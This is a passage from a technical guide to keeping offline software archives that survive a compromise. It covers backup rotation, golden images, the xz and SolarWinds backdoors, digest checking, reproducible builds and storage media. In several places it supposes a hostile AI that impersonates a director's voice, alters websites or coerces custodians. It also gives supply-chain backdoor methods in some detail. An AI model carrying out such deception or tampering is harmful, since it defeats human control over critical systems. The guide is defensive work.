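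NCSC also wants deletion requests to go through a separate channel or take effect only after a delay, with an alert that arrives even if the customer's own systems are down. It wants the same kind of alert when backups stop running, since an attacker may disable them months before doing anything visible.

CISA recommends caution with immutable storage because mistakes in the settings can be expensive. If someone locks the wrong 100 terabytes in compliance mode for ten years, the company will have to keep paying to store them. It's worth testing the settings on one small file first.

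### Write-once tape and media on a shelf

Write-once tape is still magnetic tape, so the right equipment could erase or re-record it. The cartridge carries markings that identify it as write-once, and the drive's firmware blocks overwriting. To overwrite a tape through the drive, an attacker would need to replace that firmware while the tape was in the drive.

Large tape collections often sit in a library, a cabinet with a robot that loads any tape on command. An attacker who controls the library's software can load every tape. Somebody has to remove the tapes from the cabinet to put them out of reach.

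Recordable optical discs depend less on firmware to protect their contents, because the laser can't remove the marks it makes. A hostile drive could ruin a disc by burning more marks, but it would be far harder for it to turn a stored program into a different one that still read correctly.

A cold copy is a copy on media that stay disconnected and unpowered except when someone fetches them. It is the strongest protection in the table because no command can reach it over a network. An attacker has to persuade, bribe or deceive a person who can get to it. Kutscher reports that deceiving people by telephone was already the starting point in 11% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025. An AI that can imitate a director's voice could tell a night guard to connect the discs for an urgent check.

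Opening the store should require two people to be present, each with a separate key, and neither should act on instructions that arrive only by telephone or email. The organisation should explain these rules to staff in advance and tell them that there are no exceptions for emergencies.

### While the copy is connected

Every offline copy must be connected to a computer at least once, when it is written. If that computer is compromised, the attacker can erase what is already on the disk or save altered files while the screen shows a successful write. The attacker may also be able to change the disk's firmware so that the disk later returns data different from what it stores.

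ZDNet's *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* reports an NCSC warning about organisations that had backed up their essential data but had every backup online when they were attacked. The attackers encrypted the backups along with everything else. NCSC recommends keeping at least one backup offline at any given time, according to NHS Digital's *Backups and Office 365 guidance*.

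A common way to follow that rule is to rotate several disks. Suppose a company has three and connects one each Monday in turn. An intruder who arrives on a Tuesday and stays hidden would have access to all three within three weeks. The company would need 19 disks to guarantee that one was still untouched after 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, and 158 to guarantee it after three years. Permanently retiring one disk every few months is cheaper and also leaves a copy the intruder never touched.

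*Offline backups in an online world* (James L, 2019) recommends frequent backups because less work is lost when something goes wrong. That is good advice for patient records or accounts, but every extra backup requires another connection to the backup media. A dated layer of software doesn't change, so the archivist can write it once to new, blank media and never connect those media to a networked machine again.

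Writing each layer to new media also protects the older layers, because the computer doing the writing never has access to them. Optical discs are best because they have no firmware, whereas a USB stick contains a small processor that an attacker might reprogram. The archivist should make at least two copies, one for testing and one that stays sealed. Testing with a drive that can't write to discs removes the risk of an accidental or hostile change.

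A one-way link is useful for data that changes every day. It is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. An intruder on the sending side can't browse the backup store or see whether a command worked. The receiver can't report a damaged file either, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

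The link carries infected files as well as clean ones. A specially made file could also exploit a flaw in the program that receives it, and then delete the backups without needing a reply. The receiving computer should therefore do as little as possible with incoming files, and somebody should regularly move finished copies from it to a shelf.

### Making a golden image

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends keeping golden images of important systems and updating them regularly. It also suggests storing the installers or source code separately, because some images won't install properly on different hardware. Organisations that set up cloud servers from template files should keep offline copies of the templates and check every change to them.

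That advice is meant for ransomware. An image for a recovery seed also needs protection from the machine that builds it. The following procedure is one way to provide that protection.

1. **Prepare the build machine.** Use a computer that has never been on a network, or erase one and install it from an older dated layer. Remove its wireless card.
2. **Bring in the parts.** Copy the operating system, drivers and programs from write-once discs, and compare every digest with one that somebody recorded earlier and kept elsewhere. Stop if any of them differs.
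3. **Install from a written script.** Leave out passwords, secret keys and anything else that should be unique to one machine, because every computer installed from the image would share them.
4. **Make the image from outside.** Shut the system down, start the computer from a read-only disc and copy the system disk into a file. Compute the file's digest there and again on a second computer, then write it on paper.
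5. **Test it.** Install the image on a blank machine of each model and make it do its real job. Record any attempt to contact the internet. Don't make a new image from a test machine, because running it will have changed its files.
6. **Store it offline.** Write the image to new discs, together with the script, the original parts and any licences. Send copies of the digest to people who don't hold the discs.
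7. **Refresh it on a schedule.** Once a year is reasonable for a seed, with an extra image after an important repair. Start again from the original parts instead of updating the previous image, and keep all the old images.

Building an image from scratch takes longer than installing updates on the last one. But if the last image contained an implant, every image made by updating it would too.

### How one build server poisons every image

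A hypothetical company has 400 computers and one server that builds a new golden image each month. An intruder takes over the server in early March. From then on, the server adds a hidden program to each image just before it computes the image's digest. Staff discover the intrusion in late December.

By then the company has ten bad images, dating from March to December. All ten match their recorded digests because the server computed each digest after adding the program. They also passed their tests because the hidden program did nothing during testing. Compliance-mode storage has kept all ten unchanged. If staff reinstall the 400 computers from the December image, they will give the intruder access to every computer, including any that had been clean.

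If an intruder arrived in March, a system image from February is clean, but staff can use it only if they kept it and can establish when the intruder arrived. An intruder who controls the server can probably also alter the logs that staff would use to establish that date.

In 2020, intruders in the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, added a backdoor to the company's main product as the server compiled it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

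The best defence is to have two people build the same image separately, on computers of different makes and ages, and compare the results. An intruder would then have to compromise both computers in the same way to avoid detection. The build script has to set details such as dates and random disk identifiers to fixed values, or untampered images will differ too. If fixing them all is too hard, the builders can compare the files inside the images and investigate only those that don't match.

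### Sheltered Harbor

Sheltered Harbor is a US scheme that protects bank customers' records against destructive cyberattacks. According to the American Bankers Association's page *Sheltered Harbor*, participating institutions copy critical customer account data every night in a standard format, either to their own vault or through a service provider. They also need a plan for giving customers timely access to their data and money if the bank's systems fail.

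The standard requires a vault that is encrypted, unchangeable and "completely separated from the institution's infrastructure, including all backups", as quoted by AWS, which sells storage for such vaults. So a bank can't use part of its existing backup system as the vault. An intruder who gets into the backup server should have no route to the vault.

According to ICBA, which represents community banks, independent auditors check each participant's safeguards every year, and certified institutions appear on a public registry. This is an advantage over an archive that only its owner has inspected.

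ASIFMA (2022), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, called the scheme conceptual and untested, and said the industry did not regard it as a core tool for recovering from cyberattacks. It objected that the vault holds only a snapshot of customer balances, and that the standard doesn't explain how a firm would get its services running again. ASIFMA's members have a reason to be sceptical, since they would have to pay for any vault that regulators demanded, but the objection is sound because a list of balances isn't enough to rebuild the payment system.

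The vault also stores whatever the bank's systems send it each night. If an attacker has been quietly changing balances for a month, the vault will contain a month of false balances. AWS recommends checking incoming data for malware, but a malware scanner would not flag a false balance, which is only a number. To find them, the bank would have to compare the vault with other records, such as the statements it had already sent to customers.

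A bank that also held a recovery seed could load the balances onto rebuilt computers. The seed would have to include a program that reads the standard format and a paper copy of the vault's decryption key. The bank should test the whole process on disconnected machines before an emergency.

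## Checking that an archived copy is the right one

If a release was malicious when its maker published it, a perfect copy will be malicious too. Software archives share this weakness with Sheltered Harbor's vault.

People opening an archive can use digests to establish whether a copy is authentic. To judge whether the original was harmless, they need evidence about who wrote the software, what its source code contains and how it behaves.

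### The xz backdoor

xz is a free compression program that Linux distributions use to unpack other software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of Debian and Ubuntu packages that use it at nearly 30,000. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the takeover from October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. In 2022 several people, probably invented, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

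The backdoor came almost a year later, in two parts. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid code inside files that looked like test data. Compression programs are tested on damaged files, so nobody expected these to be readable. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a tarball, the packed source archive that most distributions download. The tarball contained an altered build script missing from the project's public repository. When a distribution built xz from the tarball, the script unpacked the hidden code and added it to the finished library.

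The attacker's target was SSH, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. On Debian and Fedora, the SSH server indirectly loads the xz library. The hidden code replaced a function the server uses to check keys, which let the attacker run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The script that inserted the backdoor ran only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit PCs, probably to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March and went public the next day. By then, the distributions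 that had included the malicious versions were mostly pre-releases.

An archivist who copied Debian's development branch in mid-March 2024 would have stored the xz backdoor. The digests would have matched the official release, and the signature would have been valid because Jia Tan had signed the tarball. Comparing the file with other custodians' copies of the same release would not have exposed the backdoor, because those copies would have contained it too.

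Version 5.6.0 was public for 34 days before Freund's message, so an archivist who waited a year before archiving each release would have left it out. Waiting is a simple precaution, but it works only if somebody finds the backdoor in the meantime, and Freund found this one partly by luck.

The discovery also cast doubt on earlier versions. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund, advised against trusting even old tarballs from the project's site, because someone with the signing key could have altered those too. A digest that an outsider had recorded earlier would have shown whether a tarball had changed since then. Debian went back to version 5.4.5, which also dates from after Jia Tan took over the releases. It then stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines.

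### Evidence that the original was harmless

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building the program twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and comparing the results, which would have differed for xz. Comparing the tarball and the repository directly works less well, because honest maintainers often add manuals and ready-made scripts to their tarballs. Debian's orig-check service now tries to regenerate makers' tarballs automatically, according to Reproducible Builds (2025), a project that helps people verify finished programs against their source.

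*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a tool, Foreman, that warns when a stage of a build reads files it should not need. The researchers used Foreman while building the malicious xz, with a rule that the compiling stage should not access the test files, and it flagged the two files that held the hidden code. The rule would make sense for most projects, but the researchers chose it knowing where the code was.

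An attacker could pass both checks by putting the weakness openly in the source. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that the attacker can plausibly pass off as an honest mistake. A missing length check looks the same whether somebody forgot it or left it out on purpose, and reviewers can overlook such flaws for decades, as they did with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

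A project's current repository also doesn't prove what it contained years ago. Zacchiroli (2026) reports that, of 111 million repositories that Software Heritage had archived in at least two different states, about 1.22 million (1.1%) had rewritten histories. Some owners were only removing passwords they had published by accident. Even so, these rewrites are another reason to rely on identifiers, such as SWHIDs, recorded at the time.

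These checks take too long to do for thousands of packages, so it makes sense to start with the compiler, the kernel, the tools that unpack other software and anything that will connect to a network. The archive's record should list the checks made on each package and who made them, so that "known-good" has a specific meaning.

### Recording digests at deposit

Authenticity is easier to secure, provided the archivist does the work before sealing the archive.

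1. Compute two digests of every file, using unrelated hash functions. SHA-256 and SHA3-256 are a good pair because they have different internal designs, so a discovery that breaks one is unlikely to break the other. Do this on two computers of different makes, and stop if they disagree.
2. Write the digests into a plain text list with each file's name, size and copying date. Then compute both digests of the list itself. Changing any archived file would change its line in the list, so these two numbers cover the whole archive. Keep the list byte for byte, because even a text editor that changes the line endings will change its digest.
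3. Sign the list, so that people can tell who made it. SLH-DSA, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024, is a good choice because its security depends only on hash functions.
4. Give the list to several independent custodians. Any custodian who also holds the files should recompute the digests and not simply file the numbers.
5. Publish the list's two digests in places where nobody can quietly change them, such as printed books, public logs and dated newspapers.

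A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long, short enough to print in a classified advertisement. Surety, an American timestamping company, began printing digests in the *New York Times* in 1995. A hostile AI might alter the newspaper's website, but it would have to send people to libraries across the country to replace the paper copies.

### Public logs and timestamps

An append-only log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Sigstore, a widely used service for signing software, keeps one. Such logs arrange digests in a tree, much as Software Heritage does. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D.

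The operator computes a digest of each of the four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator then computes a digest of the first two digests together, AB, and another of the last two, CD. The digest of AB and CD together is called the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of entries.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the digest of D and the value AB. Anyone can combine C's digest with D's to get CD, combine that with AB, and compare the result with the published root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 digests.

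When entries E and F arrive, the new root is the digest of the old root and EF. Given EF, anyone who kept the old root can confirm that the first four entries are still there, unchanged.

A dishonest log operator could show the archivist one root and everybody else another. Independent witnesses make this risky by saving and comparing roots. The archivist should print the root and store the proof with the seed, because the log's servers may be down or compromised when people need them.

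To get a trusted timestamp, the archivist sends a digest of the file to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both. The file stays private. The stamp proves that the file existed by that time, if the authority was honest and its key was safe. Anyone who steals the key can make stamps with any past date, so a digest printed in a newspaper is better evidence over decades.

| Record | What it can show | What would undermine it |
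|---|---|---|
| Signature on the list | The holder of a certain key signed it | A stolen key or a broken signature method |
| Log entry | The entry existed when a witness saved the root, and nobody has changed it since | The operator and the witnesses cheating together |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | A stolen key or a dishonest authority |
| Newspaper notice | The digest existed on the day of printing | Somebody replacing the paper copies |

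Jia Tan could have obtained all four for xz 5.6.0.

### Reproducible builds

A digest of a finished program doesn't show which source code the program was built from. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition of a reproducible build: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a copy that is identical bit for bit. Several people can then compile the program separately and compare digests. If an intruder controls one build server, as at SolarWinds, that server's output will differ from everyone else's.

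Debian keeps a record of the exact environment in which it built each package. Its rebuilding service recreates that environment, compiles the source again and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. Levsen gave these success rates in May 2026:

| Debian collection | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages that suit any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Next release, forky (in development) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
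| Debian 13 (trixie) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for Debian 13 | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The security figures rest on few packages, but they matter to an archivist who wants the latest fixes.

A stricter test deliberately varies the build conditions. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's PC packages as passing it, while 3.3% compile but produce different output. The failures include two of the 20 packages in Reproducible Builds' *essential package set for forky/amd64*, ncurses and util-linux.

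Later layers should contain fewer packages that can't be reproduced. Since May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from its next release if nobody can reproduce them, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026), though exceptions are still possible.

Python software is far behind on reproducibility. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 popular Python releases in which two rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Many of the differences were superficial, and a program that ignores those accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the two tools' rebuilds from equivalent source.

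Agreement between rebuilders links the binary to its source but doesn't show that the source is harmless. Malka confirms that xz builds reproducibly, so honest rebuilders starting from the malicious tarball would all have produced the same backdoored binary. Agreement also can't expose a corrupt compiler that all the rebuilders share.

The rebuilders may share other weaknesses too. Levsen counts only five or six rebuilding services for Debian, all running the same program, and lists comparing their results through public logs as future work. Levsen, who presents the main service, asks whether people really want to put all their trust in one person. An archivist shouldn't, so two teams with different hardware could rebuild the few hundred most important packages before sealing each layer.

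### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose five custodians hold the list's digest, and the people rebuilding accept any digest that at least three of them report. Suppose also that each custodian has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having been corrupted, and that corrupted custodians all report the same false digest.

If each custodian's chance is independent of the others', the probabilities are:

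- exactly three corrupted: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

Together they give a corrupted majority a probability of about 0.9%.

A single shared flaw could corrupt all five at once, for example if they all use the same storage software or received the digest in the same email from a compromised computer. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the probability of a corrupted majority rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%. The probability that all five are corrupted rises from 0.001% to about 5%.

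| Number of custodians | Corrupted majority, no shared flaw | Corrupted majority, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

Three fully independent custodians are safer than nine who share that flaw. The risk in the last column never falls below 5%, however many custodians the archivist adds. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw to 1% lowers the risk with five custodians to 1.8%, which helps much more than increasing the number of custodians from five to nine.

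The archivist should keep copies of the digest in places that have little in common, such as a university library, a notary's office abroad and a printed newspaper, ideally sending it to each by a different route. Nobody knows how likely it is that all the copies would be compromised, and a hostile AI might find a shared flaw that the archivist had missed, or persuade or coerce the custodians.

If the people rebuilding require all five custodians to agree, they will accept a false digest only when all five are corrupted. But any one corrupted custodian can then block the recovery, and with these figures there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupted. It seems best to accept the digest that a majority gives for urgent work on disconnected machines, and to investigate any disagreement before connecting those machines to anything.

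### The check at withdrawal

A matching digest from an office computer is very weak evidence that an archived disc is the right one, because malicious software on that computer can display the expected digest whatever the disc contains. The machine that computes the digest must be a reserve machine, stored with the archive and never connected to a network.

1. Start two reserve machines of different makes from write-once discs.
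2. Test the digest program on a short text whose digest is in the printed instructions. The SHA-256 digest of "abc", for example, begins ba7816bf. Then change a letter and see whether both machines give the same new digest. A program that only repeats stored answers will fail.
3. Compute the digests of the archive's list on both machines and write them down before anyone looks at the printed ones. People who know the expected number tend to see it.
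4. Have one person read the printed digest aloud, four characters at a time, while another follows the handwritten copy.
5. If everything matches, let the machines check each file against the list.

Checking only the first eight characters of the hash is unsafe, because an attacker could make a malicious list that matches them after about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage in well under a day. Each further character makes the job 16 times harder, and matching all 64 is infeasible.

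Nobody can compute the digest of a whole disc by hand, because SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks and a 100 GB disc has about 1.6 billion of them. But people can check the program that computes it. A simple version takes roughly a hundred lines of code, so the archive can include a printed copy for a programmer to read and type into a machine with a different type of processor.

### If the cryptography has failed in the meantime

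A hash function can weaken while an archive is in storage, usually gradually. Researchers tend to find collisions (pairs of files with the same digest) first, as they did with SHA-1. Old digests are then still good evidence for software that honest people made, but not for anything from someone like Jia Tan, who could have prepared a harmful file with the same digest in advance.

In a worse failure, an attacker can make a new file that matches an existing digest. That function's digests are then useless, and people have to rely on the second function's digests. Two functions together are only about as strong as the better of the two, so the second is a backup in case the first is broken.

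At the first sign of weakness in one of the hash functions, the archivist should take out a copy, check it against the old digests, compute new ones with a sound function, and publish them as before. This has to happen while at least one of the old functions still works, because once they have all been broken, nobody could tell whether the new digests described the original files or forgeries.

If a signing key is broken, the files' digests remain intact, but people can no longer tell who signed the list. An old signature is still useful if a newspaper or log shows that it existed before anyone could have forged it, but it may be impossible to establish when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) place the weaknesses they found this year in the underlying mathematics, so the weaknesses have always existed. The companies won't publish exactly when they found them, according to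 The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), and somebody else may have found them earlier.

The two companies say that NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. But in July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a new signature method that experts had reviewed for two years. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's selection process (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*).

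Hash functions are probably the safer choice. They resemble symmetric ciphers, which use one secret key to lock and unlock data, and the same model made little progress against AES, the best-known symmetric cipher. It sped up an attack on a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, but the attack is still impractical (SC Media, *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, 2026). In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) thought the model's failure to find a stronger attack was perhaps the more significant result. Aumasson wrote this before the December announcement, which named no algorithms, so printing digests from two hash functions is still worth the small extra effort.

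Replacing the keys and certificates that the wider internet depends on is a much larger job, and it can wait until the first trusted machines are running.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем* that the US National Security Agency is particularly worried about firmware signatures and about keys built into hardware, which can be hard or impossible to replace. If a reserve computer relies on such a key and attackers can forge that key's signatures, the computer will accept their firmware as genuine. Staff should compare every firmware file with its printed digest before installing it, even if the computer would accept the file.

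## Storage media and protected sites

A printed digest is useful only if somebody can still read the disc or tape it describes. That depends on how the medium ages and where people keep it, and even more on whether a working drive survives.

### Six media compared

The usual storage media are tape, hard disks and flash memory. The newest cartridges for LTO, the most common tape format, hold 40 TB, according to StorageNewsletter's *Spectra Logic Elevates Data Preservation Density with Groundbreaking 40TB LTO-10 Cartridge*. Lauhoff (2025), of IBM, puts 2024 prices per terabyte at $75 for flash, $16 for hard disks and $2 for tape. The tape price assumes that the data compress well, but packaged software is already compressed, so the real figure is probably nearer $5. That price also covers only the cartridge, and a tape drive costs thousands of dollars.

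Storage prices may have risen since then. Watts and Barr (2026) list the cost and scarcity of equipment caused by AI demand among the Library of Congress's storage problems. Higher prices would matter mainly for a broad mirror. At Lauhoff's prices, enough flash for the 374 GB full distribution cost about $28.

Estimates of how long these media last vary widely. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* puts the life of hard disks and flash drives at several decades. But APTrust's *Exploring Trends in Archival Storage* (2025), which summarises a National Academies report, mentions doubts that hard disks are reliable beyond ten years. Planning for the shorter life is safer. Flash stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks. The industry standard for consumer drives requires a worn-out drive to keep its data for only one year without power, though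 a new one should keep it much longer.

Recordable Blu-ray discs hold up to 100 GB in the common archival versions. The maker of M-DISC, a type with a mineral-like recording layer, claims a life of up to 1,000 years. Ordinary recordable discs have often stayed readable for 20 years. Supply is a bigger worry than lifespan, since Sony stopped making recordable Blu-ray discs in 2025. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) lists the storage media that large organisations could buy in March 2026: disks, flash and two kinds of tape, but no optical discs. An archivist who chooses discs should buy spare drives now.

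The claimed lifespan of Piql's photographic film has increased over time. *A risk assessment of the Piql Preservation Services* (Agerup, Nystuen and colleagues, 2016), a study by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, gives at least 500 years. *Characterization of the chemical, biological and radiological environment* (Skogan, Bøifot and colleagues, 2022), also from FFI, gives the Svalbard vault's design aim as more than 1,000 years. The Arctic World Archive, the foundation that runs the vault, now advertises 2,000 years. Cold storage may explain part of the difference, but no film of this kind is old enough to confirm any of these figures.

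| Medium | Capacity of one unit | Lifetime, and who gives it | Price per TB | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTO-10 tape | 40 TB | About 30 years (makers) | $2 to $5, plus a drive | LTO-10 drive |
| Hard disk | 30 TB | Doubtful after 10 years (APTrust) | $16 | Built in |
| Flash drive | Usually a few TB | One year without power if worn out (industry standard) | $75 | Built in |
| Archival Blu-ray | 100 GB | Up to 1,000 years (maker) | No reliable figure | Blu-ray drive that accepts 100 GB discs |
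| Piql film | 113 GB | 500 to 2,000 years (FFI, Arctic World Archive) | No public price | Film scanner and decoding program |
| Laser-written glass | 2 to 4.8 TB | Over 10,000 years (Microsoft) | Not on sale | Microscope, camera and decoding program |

### How Project Silica stores data in glass

Microsoft's Project Silica team published its main results in *Nature* in February 2026, and *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026) quotes the paper at length. The team writes data in glass with a laser whose pulses last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Each pulse changes a tiny spot, called a voxel, inside the glass. By focusing at different depths, the laser can write hundreds of layers in a plate 2 mm thick.

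The team tested two kinds of glass. In very pure silica glass, each voxel is a microscopic elongated hole whose direction encodes the data. A plate 120 mm square holds 4.8 TB in 301 layers, a density of 1.59 gigabits per cubic millimetre. In cheaper borosilicate glass, one pulse changes how strongly a spot bends light, and the strength of the pulse encodes the data. The borosilicate plate holds only 2 TB in 258 layers, but the equipment for writing and reading it is simpler.

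Writing data to glass is slow. One beam writes silica glass at 25.6 megabits a second, so filling a 4.8 TB plate would take about 17 days. Four beams reached 65.9 megabits a second in borosilicate glass. At that speed, a full borosilicate plate takes just under three days and the 374 GB distribution about 13 hours. Simulations suggest that 16 or more beams would work.

Reading a plate takes a microscope, which photographs the layers, and a machine-learning program, which turns the noisy images into data. People can't check this program by reading its code, as they could with a short conventional program. But if it altered a file while decoding it, the result would no longer match the file's printed digest. Black (2026), who directed the research, says in *Project Silica* that a reader needs to read only about 45 MB a second. At that speed, a 4.8 TB plate takes roughly 30 hours.

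To test ageing, the team heated borosilicate glass containing written data to 440–500 °C and measured how quickly the marks faded. It applied the Arrhenius law, k = A × e^(−E/RT), where k is the rate of fading, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E depend on the material. Plotting the logarithm of k against 1/T gives a straight line, which the team extended to lower temperatures. The extended line gives a life of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature.

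The extrapolated lifetime for glass assumes that the marks fade by the same process at every temperature. The test also left out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, and a plate can break at any time if someone drops it. Even if the estimate is far off, glass would last much longer than a recovery seed needs.

Project Silica's glass storage is not yet for sale, so an archivist building a seed today has to use another medium. Black says the research finished in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. *Microsoft's Project Silica* predicts that the product will fail, because too few people buy archival storage to bring down the price of the lasers.

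### The reader matters more than the medium

Before choosing a medium, the archivist should find out whether somebody can read it in a sealed room, without an account or help from the vendor. Film that lasts a thousand years may be unreadable after ten if the only scanners need software that has to contact its maker's server.

Piql promises that people can read its film without the company or any specific technology, because the film carries everything they need. But when the film is stored in its vaults, Piql says that only its certified staff can retrieve the data. The Arctic World Archive delivers retrieved files through an online portal, which nobody should trust after a worldwide compromise. So besides the decoding program, a depositor needs a scanner and a written right to collect the reels.

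Tape drives go out of production while the cartridges are still good. LTO-10 drives can't read LTO-9 cartridges or anything older. The maker of a large tape library at the Library of Congress ended support for it in July 2026, and Watts and Barr report that the Library is turning to outside firms to keep old equipment running.

The archive should therefore hold at least two readers for each medium, with their cables, adapter cards, drivers and manuals, as well as source code for the program that interprets the format. A hard disk includes its own reader, but that also means a single failed motor or circuit board can make all its data inaccessible. (Stored electronics age too, so the readers need testing along with the computers.)

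### How many tape drives to store

An LTO-10 drive reads 400 MB a second, so one drive would take about 15 hours to read the 21 TB Arctic snapshot. The table assumes that the drives run without pausing and share the work evenly.

| Collection | One drive | Four drives | Ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, 374 GB | 16 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Arctic snapshot, 21 TB | 15 hours | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
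| Every Debian version, 172 TB | 5 days | 30 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 PB | 29 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Software Heritage, 3 PB | 87 days | 22 days | 9 days |

Real recoveries would be slower. The maker quoted by StorageNewsletter says the tape drive is about 50% faster than the latest 30 TB hard disks, so copying 21 TB from tape to one of those disks would take about 22 hours. Extra tape drives help only if the data are on several cartridges, because only one drive can read a cartridge at a time. All 21 TB would fit on a single cartridge.

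One tape drive is fast enough to read a seed of a few terabytes, but it might fail in storage. If each drive had a 20% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, storing three drives instead of one would reduce the chance of having no working drive from 20% to 0.8%. The failures may not be independent, because IBM makes the mechanism inside current LTO drives of every brand. A second copy on optical discs protects against a fault that all the tape drives share.

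A petabyte fills 25 cartridges, and using ten drives would cut the time to read them all to three days. A printed index is much cheaper and shows people which cartridge holds the compilers, so they can start work within the hour while the other drives read the rest.

### Checking and copying on a schedule

A storage medium's lifespan matters a lot for a recovery seed, because every fixity check or move to a newer medium connects a copy to a machine that might be compromised. A fixity check recomputes the digests of stored files to find decay or alteration. Libraries do this often and keep moving their collections to newer media. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Leaders Offer Insight on Preserving Digital History* lists a talking point from an old Library of Congress meeting that a medium's life of 20 to 30 years is irrelevant because of this constant copying.

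The schedule below assumes one test copy and three sealed copies at different sites, all on write-once media. Staff use only machines that have never been connected to a network.

| When | What staff do | What they expose |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Read back every copy on a different drive from the one that wrote it | Every copy, one at a time |
| Every year | Read the whole test copy and inspect the seals on the others | The test copy |
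| Years 3, 6 and 9 | Open one sealed copy, a different one each time, read it and reseal it | One sealed copy, for a few hours |
| Every 5 years | Replace any extra copies on hard disk or flash | One source copy and the new drives |
| Year 10, or sooner if the maker drops the drive | Write new copies from one sealed copy, check them on a second machine and keep the old ones | One source copy, and all the new copies |
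| After any unreadable file | Check one more copy from the same batch, then replace the batch if that has errors too | One or two copies |

This schedule needs 13 connections over the first nine or ten years, not counting the first week or replacements, while checking all four copies every year would need 40 in ten years. Under this schedule, a machine compromised in year 2 could reach at most one sealed copy before year 6.

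However, decay can go unnoticed for up to nine years. If each sealed copy has a 1% chance a year of becoming unreadable (also an invented figure), the chance over nine years is about 8.6%. The chance of losing all three is only 0.06% if they fail independently. Discs from the same bad batch would tend to fail together, so the archivist should buy from different makers.

The copying in year 10 is the most dangerous step because one machine writes every new copy. Staff should therefore keep the old media even if the new copies pass every check.

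Film scanners and Silica's microscopes, like read-only disc drives, can't change the data they read. A tape drive can write, so staff should set the cartridge's write-protect switch, although that protection depends on the drive's firmware. Black says glass needs no routine checks for decay, which may be its best feature for an offline archive.

### Fire, flood and theft

Agerup and colleagues examined what could go wrong with Piql film in ordinary office or industrial buildings. They found that its weak point was the thin gelatine layer that holds the data.

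Flames in a room fire reach 600 to 1,200 °C, while the film's plastic base melts at about 260 °C and its box at 170 °C. Reels away from the flames have a good chance of surviving, because the film can withstand 121 °C for a day. Archivists storing any medium should check a fire safe's rating before buying it, because a safe for paper may let the inside reach about 177 °C, which would ruin discs and tapes. A safe for data media should keep the inside below about 52 °C.

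Water could reach more reels than a fire would. The data survive if someone promptly washes and dries the film; otherwise, the layers stick together. Agerup and colleagues expected warm or dirty floodwater to destroy the gelatine, though nobody had tested this properly. Waterproof bags and a site above the flood line are inexpensive ways to protect the reels.

Insiders were one of the most serious risks in the study. Anyone with access to an automated vault could order a reel and walk out with it, or cut out a few frames and splice the film. A digest check would expose the missing frames, but only another copy could replace them. Malicious software could also switch the reel numbers in the vault's computer, which records where each reel is stored. Staff therefore need a printed shelf list and reel labels they can read by eye.

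An intruder could also alter files while the production system was preparing them for film, before any of these protections applied. The depositor should read back the finished reel and check the recovered files against digests made before sending the originals.

War can destroy any building, so the best defence is to keep copies far apart and in different countries. At least one should be close enough to reach by road, because flights may have stopped.

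### Why an electromagnetic pulse might come from the human side

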